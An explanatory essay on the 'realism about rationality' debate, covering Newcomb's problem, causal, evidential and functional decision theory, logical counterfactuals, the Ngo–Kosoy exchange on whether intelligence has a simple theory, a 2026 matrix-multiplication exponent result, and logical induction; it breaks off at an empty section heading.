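# Realism about rationality: the dispute over whether a uniquely correct decision theory exists

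## Decision theories, logical counterfactuals and the research programme in dispute

Realism about rationality is the view that reasoning and intelligence obey simple, precise laws that researchers can discover, like the laws of motion. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase in September 2018 and counted belief in an "ideal" decision theory among the signs of the view. The dispute that followed was partly about whether there is one correct way to decide, which nobody has yet written down, or only a collection of useful methods, each suited to some problems. The participants also disagreed about how much the answer mattered for making AI safe.

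### Newcomb's problem

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among options, given what an agent believes and what it wants. (An agent here is anything that chooses: a person, a company, a program.) The theories at issue all start from expected utility. The agent takes each option in turn, lists the outcomes that might come about if it took that option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the products. It then picks the option with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the total for an act *a* in roughly this form:

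EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and U(o) is the value of *o* to the agent. The hooked arrow stands for "if the agent did *a*, then *o* would happen". On their account, the rival theories share this formula but interpret the arrow differently.

In most everyday choices, every reading of the arrow leads to the same act. The standard case where the readings lead to different acts is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which contains $1,000, and an opaque box B, which contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already guessed what the agent will do. She put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only box B, and she can no longer change the contents. Should the agent take both boxes or only box B?

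In evidential decision theory (EDT) the arrow is ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks how likely each outcome is, given the news that it has taken the act, and chooses the act that would be the best news. Taking only box B is good evidence that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box; taking both is good evidence that she left it empty. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time whichever way the agent chooses, the sums are:

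- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So the evidential theorist takes one box, because one-boxing has the higher total by a wide margin. With these prizes, it has the higher total whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so she doesn't need to be almost infallible.

Causal decision theory (CDT) has the agent count only what the act would bring about. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a common way to make this exact. One draws a causal graph, cuts the links into the agent's action from its causes, sets the action by hand, and works out the effects downstream. In Newcomb's problem, the choice does not affect the contents of box B, so the probability *p* that the box is full is the same for either choice. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and two-boxing is worth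 $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000. Two-boxing comes out ahead by exactly $1,000, whatever the agent thinks *p* is.

Neither calculation contains a mistake. The disagreement is about which "if" an agent should use. Choosing the theory whose agents earn more in Newcomb's problem doesn't settle it, because EDT gives answers that seem wrong in other cases. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking does not cause cancer. A causal agent smokes, while an evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing for its health.

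### Updateless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a decision rule under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, and built on a proposal Wei Dai made in 2009.

In Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent chooses a policy, a complete plan of what to do on each possible observation, before it takes its actual observations into account. It evaluates each policy by supposing that its decision algorithm produces that policy wherever the algorithm runs or someone predicts it. If box B were transparent too, a UDT agent that saw the million would still leave the $1,000, since the predictor put the million there only because she expected the agent to do so.

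In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. When it imagines a different output, it also imagines a difference in everything that depends on the function, such as an accurate prediction of its choice, and holds everything else fixed. FDT has much in common with updateless decision theory (UDT). Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that FDT originally meant, more or less, UDT-style approaches, and in the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent also chooses among policies.

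The idea is easiest to see when the agent faces a copy of itself instead of a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic programs playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal agent assigns some probability *p* to the other's cooperation, treats it as independent of its own move, and finds that cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1. It therefore defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1. But identical programs in identical positions make the same move, so two of the four outcomes in that calculation are impossible. The only possible results are 2 for both or 1 for both. An agent following UDT or FDT compares those two and cooperates purely out of self-interest.

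In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent serves as the copy, so an FDT agent calculates the same expected payoffs as an EDT agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The two theories disagree about the smoking lesion. The lesion does not compute the agent's decision, so an FDT agent treats the chance of cancer as unaffected by its choice and smokes.

### Why these theories need logical counterfactuals

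A deterministic algorithm has only one output for a given input. If an agent's decision function returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336 in every possible world, to use Yudkowsky and Soares's example. Yet to compare its options, the agent has to work out what would follow if the function returned "both boxes". A statement about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output is called a logical counterfactual.

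The usual tools for hypothetical reasoning, conditional probability and causal intervention, both fail here. An agent that knows it will take one box gives probability zero to taking both, so the formula for the probability of anything "given that I take both" becomes zero divided by zero. Adding a little uncertainty makes the formula defined but not sensible. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is nearly certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the best action, it should conclude that it is damaged, and it may reject the action for that reason. Causal intervention fails for a different reason. It changes one physical act but not the copy's act, which is why the causal agent considered impossible scenarios.

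Plain deduction is no better, because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points this out in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critique that grew out of his referee's report on the FDT paper. If the supposition that FDT recommends two boxes works like the opening line of a proof by contradiction, it follows both that box B is empty and that it holds a million dollars. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows that a related problem can lead a simple proof-searching agent to take a $5 bill instead of a $10 one.

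Yudkowsky and Soares consider avoiding the impossible supposition by having the agent ask what would happen if it used some other decision function, which is a possible state of affairs. They find that this gains nothing, because the predictor has modelled the function the agent really runs, and the agent must still imagine the predictor acting as though that function behaved otherwise. Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose only that it is the kind of agent who picks a given option, an ordinary claim that might be true or false. He complains that their paper gives no reason for having the agent suppose a mathematical falsehood instead.

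Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, but they call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that may well be a contradiction. The comparison gives them limited support, because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is false, whereas the difficult case for FDT is an agent that can prove which option it will take and must still evaluate the others. The missing account matters a good deal for realism because, without it, "the output that would have the best results" has no exact meaning in general, and FDT is only an outline of a candidate for the correct theory, with a central part missing.

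### Agent foundations around 2018

Work on this gap belonged to agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical research on ideal agents and on agents that are part of the world they act in. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, put decision theory under the heading "highly reliable agent designs", and critics often called the programme HRAD. The heading also covered logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not had time to prove or refute. By the end of 2018 MIRI had recast the agenda. Its *2018 in review* (2019) presents the parts as approaches to one central difficulty, that nobody knows how to characterise good reasoning and decision-making for an agent embedded in its environment. Demski and Garrabrant contrast such an agent with a person playing a video game, who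 stands outside the game, can hold all of it in mind, and affects it only through the controller. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, is made of the same stuff, may meet copies of itself, and has to reason about its own workings. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant forecast "modest" progress in decision theory, 3 out of 5, the same mark MIRI had given itself in each of the three previous years.

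The argument that decision theory matters for AI safety began from the limits of testing. Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 paper describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm, set to evolve an oscillating circuit, turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A system cleverer than its designers will meet situations they never thought to test. Soares and Fallenstein argue that to trust the system in those situations, the designers need to understand why its way of deciding is a good one, and that people who cannot define the best decision even in theory are probably not ready to build approximations to it. Nobody expected to run the ideal procedure. MIRI called this kind of research deconfusion, and Demski, in *Deconfusion*, quotes its definition as getting to where one can "think about a given topic without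 continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The 2014 argument seems to assume that there is a best decision to define, and whether the research needed that assumption became one of the main points in dispute.

### The participants

Ngo doubted that realism about rationality was a good assumption, and he linked this doubt to his scepticism about agent foundations. He expected intelligence to resist neat formalisation, as an organism's evolutionary fitness does. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, held nearly the opposite view. Kosoy argued that particular minds are messy, but that a fairly simple abstract theory of intelligence in general ought to exist, because people use rationality to find the laws of physics and it is in that sense more fundamental than those laws.

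Although Abram Demski was a MIRI researcher and a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, he did not defend the position Ngo had described. He thought rationality was somewhat more like fitness than momentum, and denied that the question was a crux, meaning a belief that would change one's mind about the value of MIRI's research if it were reversed. Rohin Shah, who was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley in August 2019, thought it mattered more. He expected theories of rationality to remain too imprecise to support a long chain of further work ending in a safe AI system. In the notes on Rice's wiki, the tentative distinction between the two sceptics is that Ngo doubted that a neat mathematical theory exists, while Shah doubted that the research would do much to align AI. Daniel Filan replied to Shah that people build successfully on quite loose theories, such as those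 of business management and political liberalism. He was more hopeful that a mathematical theory of embedded agents could support further work.

Another part of the dispute was about what "correct" could mean. Most of the debate took place in the rationalist community around the website LessWrong, and many members of that community deny that there are any facts about what an agent should do or believe. In *Realism and Rationality*, posted on LessWrong in September 2019, Ben Garfinkel argued that this denial is in tension with some of the community's core interests and positions. Bensinger defended MIRI's work on more modest grounds. In his *Comment on decision theory*, he wrote that the aim was not to make AI systems "decision-theoretic", and that puzzles such as counterfactuals and coordination revealed holes in the current understanding of good reasoning.

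Wei Dai, whose theory prompted much of this work, counted at least five positions on the nature of morality and normativity that a realist about rationality could hold, plus a sixth that denies realism. Dai did not claim to know which of the six was right.

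## Whether rationality can be captured by a simple mathematical theory

The claim that there is one correct decision theory is more plausible if good reasoning follows exact laws. Ngo's 2018 essay examined whether it does by comparing a concept from physics with one from biology.

### Momentum and fitness

In Ngo's original sense, a realist about rationality thinks that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can write precise equations for it and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but Ngo argued that no biologist could write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because fitness depends on the organism's genes, body, behaviour and everything around it, and a full formula would have to describe practically all of that.

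He listed nine ideas that seem natural to someone with this outlook:

1. A simple yet powerful theory describes human intelligence, or intelligence in general.
2. There is an "ideal" decision theory.
3. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, will very likely be an agent.
4. Turing machines (an abstract model of a computer) and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces some data) are foundational to the theory of knowledge.
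5. Given certain evidence for a claim, there is an objectively right degree of confidence to have in it, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.
6. Aumann's agreement theorem applies usefully to people. It says that ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities, and who know each other's conclusions, cannot go on disagreeing.
7. Morality is rather like mathematics, in that some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct.
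8. It roughly makes sense to define what humanity wants as the result of an idealised process of reflection (a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition), and the result would not depend much on morally arbitrary details.
9. Contradictory preferences or beliefs are very bad, even when there is no clear way for them to do any harm.

Ngo did not say that all nine were false. He was fairly optimistic about using mathematics to describe the world but less so about using it to describe intelligent thought, whereas a realist would be more optimistic about intelligent thought.

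The nine ideas differ in kind. The claim that AGI will be an agent is a forecast about machines, while the claim that contradictory preferences are bad is about how one ought to think, and a person could easily accept one and reject the other. The two ideas that matter most for decision theory are that a simple theory of intelligence exists and that an ideal decision theory exists. The first could be true without the second, since causal and evidential decision theory are both simple and precise yet disagree about Newcomb's problem. A realist who believes both therefore needs a further argument to get from one to the other.

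The answer also depends on what counts as a simple theory. AIXI is already a compact mathematical definition of an ideal agent. An AIXI agent considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Ngo refused to count brute-force approaches like this, for the same reason that he would not call physics a simple yet powerful description of biology. Every cell obeys the laws of physics, but someone who knows only those laws knows very little about cells. Kosoy did count AIXI, though only as part of the foundation of a larger theory.

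### Ngo's reasons for doubt

Ngo wrote the essay more to explain his position than to justify it, but he gave one main reason for doubting that a simple theory can capture rationality. Human and animal intelligence is messy, and so are the concepts people think with and the inferences they draw. Neural networks, the nearest thing to a replica of human intelligence, are messy too. He considered the reply that people cope with a huge range of problems that evolution never prepared them for, which suggests some general principle at work. He answered that an animal can also do well in a new environment, and this doesn't imply that its fitness must follow a simple formula.

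Ngo also worried about applying a useful model beyond the situations it suits. Treating people as consistent agents with beliefs and goals works well in daily life. Some theorists then imagine a far more intelligent agent with the same beliefs and goals, or base their ethics on the model. Ngo asked whether these theorists are like engineers who use Newton's physics in place of relativity and go wrong only in extreme cases, or more like cavemen who reason about outer space from their everyday feel for how objects move.

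A conversation about morality prompted the essay. Ngo told a friend that evolution had given people a jumble of moral intuitions, so it was fine if some of them contradicted each other. The friend objected that nobody can just accept a contradiction, and compared it to adopting the intuition that 51 (3 × 17) is prime as an axiom. Ngo thought that moral preferences were closer to tastes in food. The friend then argued that such a contradiction would wreck Ngo's thinking if someone scaled his mind up to a far larger brain. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might still be a patchwork, as people are, and that there might be no single right way to scale him up.

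None of this shows that a simple theory is impossible, and Ngo didn't claim that it did. When a reader remarked that he had described the view he rejected but not his own, he replied that his own was mostly a default scepticism. Most things can't be formalised, he said, and he asked why intelligence should be an exception. He added that the realists he had in mind expected both that some formal theory exists and that some of the current formalisms would prove useful.

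Another reader defended that bet with a parable. Centuries ago, one group of astronomers says that the planets must follow a simple mathematical rule, and guesses that they move in circles. A rival group says that nature always has exceptions and that no simple rule will ever be found. The first group is wrong about the circles, but its successors keep looking and discover how planets move, while the rival group has no reason to look. Ngo agreed about the planets, but asked the reader to imagine the same argument among sociologists studying what makes people happy, or investors studying what makes start-ups succeed. In those fields people make progress by trying things out, while the theorists might spend years on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications. Another commenter replied that the search for simple laws had been most successful in the study of computation, which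 is surely closer to AI than sociology is. The parable is a fair reason to keep looking for a theory, but it is a reason to expect one only if intelligence resembles the sciences where simple laws have been found, which was the point in dispute.

Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár had already raised the question in a technical report on what they called the intelligibility of intelligence. Ngo hadn't seen the report when he wrote his essay. One reader, who wished Ngo had argued for or against realism instead of just describing it, recommended the report for its treatment of the evidence on both sides.

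### Kosoy's argument for a simple theory

Kosoy thought that there was a principled way to tell which subjects have simple theories. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some subjects take more specifying than others. To study the Earth, one must pick it out from all the planets there could be. To study planets in general, one needn't.
2. Occam's razor favours simple theories, so a good theory should be about as complex as the specification of its subject and not much more.
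3. Rationality is what tells a reasoner how to arrive at correct beliefs, including correct beliefs about physics. It is therefore more fundamental than physics, and takes very little specifying.
4. So there should be a simple theory of rationality in general.

If this is right, the messiness that struck Ngo comes from looking at particular minds. Nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, because Africa is one arbitrary continent, but a fairly simple physics of planets could still describe which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely. Similarly, Kosoy's theory was meant to describe the whole space of possible minds, in which the human brain is one arbitrary point, full of quirks from its biological hardware and evolutionary accident.

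Kosoy pictured the science of intelligence as a tower. The bottom floor holds the principles that apply to any reasoner, including limits on computing power that can be stated without mentioning a particular kind of computer. For instance, a task that takes polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) on one ordinary computer also takes polynomial time on any other. Exact running times vary with the model of computer, so they belong one floor up, where the theory is messier. The floors above that deal with the hardware, the agent's senses and means of action, its goals, its environment and its software. Scientists use mathematics on every floor, but on the higher ones their models are less accurate or contain more numbers that they have to measure.

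One reader objected to the third premise, arguing that only the physical world really exists and that everything else is a model for navigating it. Kosoy replied that physics, as people know it, is itself a set of models, and that rationality supplies the rules for making them. Kosoy also suggested that making decisions may be more fundamental than forming beliefs. In some anthropic puzzles, where an agent typically can't tell which of several copies of itself it is, assigning probabilities seems meaningless, but Kosoy thought that functional decision theory or something like it still picks out a correct decision. This claim is ambitious, since the theory still lacks an account of logical counterfactuals.

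The second premise seems to me the weakest, or at any rate the one that does the most unearned work.

Scientists use Occam's razor to choose among theories that fit the facts, but it does not guarantee that a simple theory will fit. The question of which computer programs eventually stop is easy to state, but Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can answer it for every program. Ngo made a related point with noughts and crosses, which people can analyse completely using mathematics, although mathematics is far more complex than the game. Rationality might likewise produce simple theories even if no simple theory describes it. Ngo found Kosoy's intuition somewhat compelling, but he thought that Kosoy had restated their disagreement rather than argued for one side. Kosoy insisted that it was an argument, based on Occam's razor.

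They also disagreed about the biology. Kosoy said that fitness can be defined perfectly well as the expected number of descendants of an organism or a gene, and that biologists routinely study evolution with mathematical models. Momentum is also less tidy than it looks, because it is no longer well defined in some of the spacetimes of general relativity. Ngo answered that one could similarly define intelligence as expected performance on a broad range of tasks. That definition would provide a way to measure intelligence, but he wanted a model of how it works.

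By this stage, Ngo and Kosoy both accepted that there is an abstract mathematical theory of evolution and that no simple equation describes a particular bird. Ngo doubted that the abstract theory would be much help in building a better bird, and he expected an abstract theory of intelligence to be equally unhelpful for building AI. Much of the dispute was therefore about usefulness, and Kosoy's main reply on that point was a comparison with cryptography.

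The closest thing to an existing mathematics of intelligence was computational learning theory, which includes proofs about how well an algorithm that learns from examples will do on new ones. Ngo counted it as evidence for realism, but as far as he knew, it had played no important part in the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Kosoy thought it had played a minor part, since some deep-learning methods are adaptations of simpler algorithms that come with proofs. Kosoy also attributed the poor understanding of deep learning to the youth of the field, and noted that people built engines before they had thermodynamics. The engine example shows that a theory can arrive late, not that one will, and if anything it supports Ngo's observation that builders can make a lot of progress without one.

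As further evidence, Ngo noted that most human reasoning is nothing like a mathematical proof. People link vague concepts and notice useful patterns, and nobody was close to formalising how they do it. Kosoy replied that a mind can run on a mathematical principle without containing a description of it, just as mathematicians can fully understand a learning algorithm even though nothing in its memory describes the algorithm. Ngo accepted this but still thought the failure to formalise ordinary reasoning was some evidence for his view.

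### Matrix multiplication as a test case

Another commenter had agreed with Kosoy but changed sides after reading Ngo's essay. The commenter gave an example from computing, where evolutionary accidents can't explain the complexity. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the textbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and a far more complicated one takes about n^2.4. The commenter wrote that "algorithms don't get simpler as they get better". If the same is true of minds, the best ones might have no simple description.

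Kosoy thought one of two things was probably true of matrix multiplication. There might be a lowest possible exponent, a method that gets as close to it as anyone likes, and a proof that no method can beat it, all simple enough for human mathematicians to find and understand. Or the methods might grow longer without limit as the exponent fell, and it might be hopelessly hard to compute a method for a given exponent, in which case Kosoy expected mathematicians to find an understandable proof of this. Either way, people would understand matrix multiplication in the sense in which Kosoy expected them to understand intelligence. Kosoy added that if intelligence involved an endless series of ever longer algorithms, AGI would probably be a long way off, because evolution had put far more into the search than people could easily match.

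This notion of understanding is broad enough to include a proof that no simple answer exists. Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable would qualify. Even so, Kosoy's two cases don't cover everything. The commenter pointed out that machine learning can produce an algorithm that works well but has a long description and is hard to prove anything about. Perhaps human intelligence is like that, and some complicated things are intractable.

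### The exponent is 9/4

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4. On November 24 it released a 111-page paper, *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, in which its AI proved that no method can do better. Most of the mathematicians Kosoy was relying on had guessed wrong. Kosoy had mentioned the prevailing conjecture that the exponent was 2, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled colleagues who were extremely confident of it. Aaronson had expected a proof of any exponent above 2 to be nearly as hard as P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

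People can follow the method itself. Pass (2026) rebuilt it as an explicit recipe in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. Like the first fast method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, it cuts each matrix into blocks and multiplies them with fewer block products than the textbook method needs. Strassen used seven products where the textbook uses eight. Repeating this step inside each block lowers the exponent to about 2.81.

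Pass gets a better saving from a trick with polynomials, which multiplies a polynomial A by each of the polynomials P₁, P₂ and so on up to P_{c+1}, using only c multiplications. The trick first forms the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the variable, and multiplies each by A. Shifting the results by suitable powers of z and adding them cancels everything except AP₁ and a shifted copy of AP_{c+1}. When c is large enough, these two terms don't overlap, so one can read off AP₁ and work out the other products from it one at a time. This alone gives no real gain, because the differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials. The saving comes from an extra product, part of which fits in the empty stretch between the two remaining terms. Pass then applies the trick in many variables at once to multiply the gain, and converts the result into a rule for multiplying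 blocks of matrices.

For any whole number c from 2 upwards, the recipe can reach every exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 2 this is exactly 3, no better than the textbook method. With c = 10 it is about 2.367, below the record of 2.371177 set by the older line of methods. With c = 1,000 it is about 2.251, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

This strongly favours Kosoy's tidier case. There is a lowest exponent, and one fixed recipe produces a method for any target above it, so finding a method for a given exponent is not hopelessly hard. The commenter's pattern also looks weaker than it did in 2018. The earlier records came from repeatedly refining one approach, whereas the drop to 9/4 came from a different starting point with a fairly short explanation. The pattern still holds to some extent, since the recipe is much more complicated than Strassen's method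 and Pass calls the resulting algorithm "galactic", meaning that its hidden constants are so large that nobody would use it.

Kosoy had also said that human mathematicians would be able to find and understand all this, and the evidence for that is mixed. They had worked on the problem for more than fifty years, but an AI found both halves of the answer. People might eventually have found it themselves, but the case can't be cited as an example of humans finding the simple theory. Understanding the method was much easier for mathematicians than finding it. Besides Pass, Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, had written their own accounts by early November.

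The proof that nothing beats 9/4 is harder to follow. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines it as a proof by contradiction. A faster method could be used repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. The outline is short, but most of the 111 pages are spent on the shrinking. People can evidently follow some of it, since Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians reading the proof spotted an important result about circuits that OpenAI had overlooked. It is still an open question whether the whole argument is simple enough to count as understandable in Kosoy's sense.

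The matrix multiplication result has limited implications for rationality. Matrix multiplication is an exact task with an exact measure of efficiency, so "the best possible exponent" has a definite meaning even when nobody knows its value. Nobody has defined "the best possible reasoner" in a way both sides accept. The result is a good answer to someone who thinks better algorithms must always be messier, but a much weaker one to Ngo, who doubted partly whether intelligence can be precisely specified at all.

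### Ngo's change of mind

In a later comment on the essay, Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically over the previous few years, and that he now basically endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised as rationality realism. In particular, he said that people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. In 2018 he had used sociology as his example of a field where the search for elegant equations is fruitless, and had compared moral preferences to tastes in food.

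Ngo also endorsed another commenter's description of a rich field of study, much of it still undiscovered, that includes Turing's work on computation, Gödel's on logic, Darwin's on evolution and Pascal's on probability. He would call this field the study of intelligent agency and put game theory near its centre. He accepted an offer to do agent foundations research, which he had been sceptical about in 2018, but the organisation later withdrew the offer. He wrote that one of the main attractions was that its researchers took seriously the idea of deep, principled theories of intelligence that nobody has discovered yet.

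This rests on his belief that the principles of agency are "scale-free", meaning that the same ones apply to agents of very different sizes, from parts of a single mind to companies and whole societies. He concludes that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI alignment, and vice versa. If he is right, the messiness of brains matters less than he once thought. A principle that holds for both a person and a government can't depend on the details of neurons, so it might be simple even though every brain and government is complicated.

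Ngo therefore comes close to Kosoy's conclusion, but for a different reason. Kosoy expected a simple theory because of the role rationality plays in all other knowledge, while Ngo expects one because he thinks he sees the same patterns at many scales. Ngo's reason is more empirical and easier to test. It could fail if the resemblance between a mind and a society turned out to be loose, as such resemblances often are. The theory that would settle the matter doesn't exist yet.

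It is unclear whether his change of mind extends to decision theory. He said he would have to reread his essay to work out exactly how close he now was to the view in it, and he did not revisit each of the nine ideas. Someone who believes in scale-free principles of agency could still doubt that they single out one ideal rule for choosing.

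## Whether perfect rationality is well defined as intelligence increases

In 2020, before he changed his mind about realism, Ngo proposed a narrower definition of it in an exchange with Demski in the comments on his 2018 essay. He later added a note to the essay calling that comment a better summary of what he had been trying to convey.

In this 2020 sense, a realist about rationality holds that as a reasoner becomes more intelligent, it approaches a well-defined limit, which is perfect rationality. Ngo doubted this, and also doubted that the limiting case would reveal much about the AI systems whose behaviour worried people. He had chosen the word "rationality" because people who use it tend to assume that a perfect version exists. "Intelligence" carries no such assumption, since one person can be more intelligent than another even if nothing counts as perfectly intelligent, just as one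 whole number can be larger than another even though there is no largest.

Ngo separated the claim that perfect rationality is well defined from the claim that intelligence is intelligible, which concerns how lawlike the best description of its workings is. Someone could expect good laws of learning and still deny that they describe a perfect learner. Whether perfect rationality is well defined matters more for decision theory, because the "ideal" decision theory is most naturally the rule that a perfectly rational agent would follow. If no such agent is possible, a realist has to explain what "ideal" means another way.

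### How a thing functions and what it is

Demski objected that biologists need the theory of evolution even if fitness is an inexact notion, and that MIRI was looking for a comparable theory of agents. Ngo answered that his essay had conflated two kinds of understanding.

Understanding how fitness works means studying what makes existing organisms fit, such as their organs and circulatory systems. Some of this knowledge extends to organisms that don't exist yet, and some of it is mathematical. Graph theory, for instance, is probably useful for finding the best way to wire up nerves. Understanding what fitness is means reducing a rough idea to a more exact one. Before evolutionary theory, people might have thought of fitness as the number and quality of an organism's offspring. The theory connects it to how common different versions of a gene are in a population.

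People can understand a lot about how something functions before they understand its nature. Physicists, for example, worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew that the current in a wire is a flow of electrons. Knowing about electrons then let them explain cases that had been puzzling when they thought only in terms of circuits. Ngo concluded that a really good understanding of how something functions eventually requires understanding its nature.

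Ngo had assumed that MIRI was studying how intelligence functions, but Demski's comments persuaded him that it was studying the nature of intelligence. He still objected to the method, because he thought that work on AIXI, logical induction and decision theory tried to find the nature of intelligence by analysing what happens as intelligence increases without limit. Einstein had made progress in physics by imagining extreme speeds, but Ngo wasn't sure that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live arbitrarily long or have arbitrarily many children. He allowed that Malthus had done something similar with populations, but he thought the main insights might have come from observing particular organisms. Even given the theory of evolution, he didn't think that "perfect fitness" made sense.

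Perfect rationality might not be well defined, just as perfect biological fitness might not be. A fish that lays more eggs can put less into each one, and a trait that helps in one lake can be harmful in another. A biologist can compare two fish in the same lake without any idea of a perfect fish. The comparison with intelligence is weaker in one respect, because some trade-offs in thinking come from limited time and memory. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would not have to choose between a fast answer and an accurate one. Whether it would be perfectly rational depends on what it would need besides computing power.

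### Demski's reply and logical induction

Demski agreed with much of this. He also doubted that perfect rationality was a real limit, and he thought agent foundations might have put too much emphasis on it. But he disagreed about what the researchers were doing with the ideal. They had inherited it from Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent has a probability for everything and maximises expected utility. He said they were sceptical of it and were trying to break it down and fit it into the physical world.

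His main example was logical induction, which Ngo had counted as a study of the limit. A perfect Bayesian is certain of every logical truth. If a distant digit of π is 7, she must assign that statement probability 1, even if computing the digit would take longer than the age of the universe. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a standard for reasoners that can't do this.

The standard treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market that opens once a day. The traders are all the betting strategies a computer can carry out in polynomial time, and they buy and sell shares in mathematical statements. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if false. Each day, a theorem prover publishes a few more results, and a trader's holdings could have any value consistent with the results so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within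 some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit its prices.

Suppose a statement and its negation are each priced at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 in total, pay out exactly $1, and keep 20 cents. If the market kept making this mistake, the trader's profits would have no limit, so a logical inductor has to stop making it.

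The same mechanism forces it to learn patterns it can't prove. Suppose it prices "this digit of π is 7" at 30 cents for a long series of digits that the theorem prover hasn't reached. If about a tenth of them are 7s, a trader can gain an average of 20 cents per share by selling these shares. The price must therefore move towards 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits better than that. Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the standard. It pools all the traders, limits how much each can lose, and sets each day's prices so that the pool can make almost no profit. It would be extremely slow, but a computer could in principle run it.

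Demski argued that this theory describes rationality as a way of improving under limits on computation, rather than as a perfect state. A logical inductor only has to learn the patterns that fast strategies could exploit. Its probabilities become perfectly coherent in the limit, so the Bayesian ideal remains. But two logical inductors can end up with different probabilities for statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute, so there is no single limiting set of beliefs. The standard is also less practical than the word "bounded" suggests, because it allows a reasoner to be badly wrong for any finite number of days.

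Ngo liked the point about boundedness but still doubted the strategy of starting with an ideal and then making it realistic. He argued that this approach won't achieve much if the ideal is incoherent. For example, if AIXI isn't useful to study, then neither, probably, is AIXItl, a computable version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. He cautioned that he knew almost nothing about AIXItl and had not yet made the argument compellingly.

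The example is reasonable, since Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes starting assumptions under which AIXItl takes no actions at all. Demski didn't defend AIXItl, which he thought forced an uncomputable idea into a computable form. He thought logical induction had made reasoning computable by solving a new set of problems. He also defended the Bayesian starting point, arguing that multiplying payoffs by probabilities helps in choosing among gambles and that probability theory has proved useful to statisticians and in everyday thinking.

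Logical induction is a good answer to Ngo's argument as it applies to beliefs. Certainty about every logical truth is an unattainable but coherent ideal, and relaxing it led to a new theory. For Ngo's argument to succeed, there must be an ideal that is not well defined even with unlimited computing power. The obvious place to look for one is in the theory of agents that act as well as predict.

### AIXI's dependence on its starting assumptions

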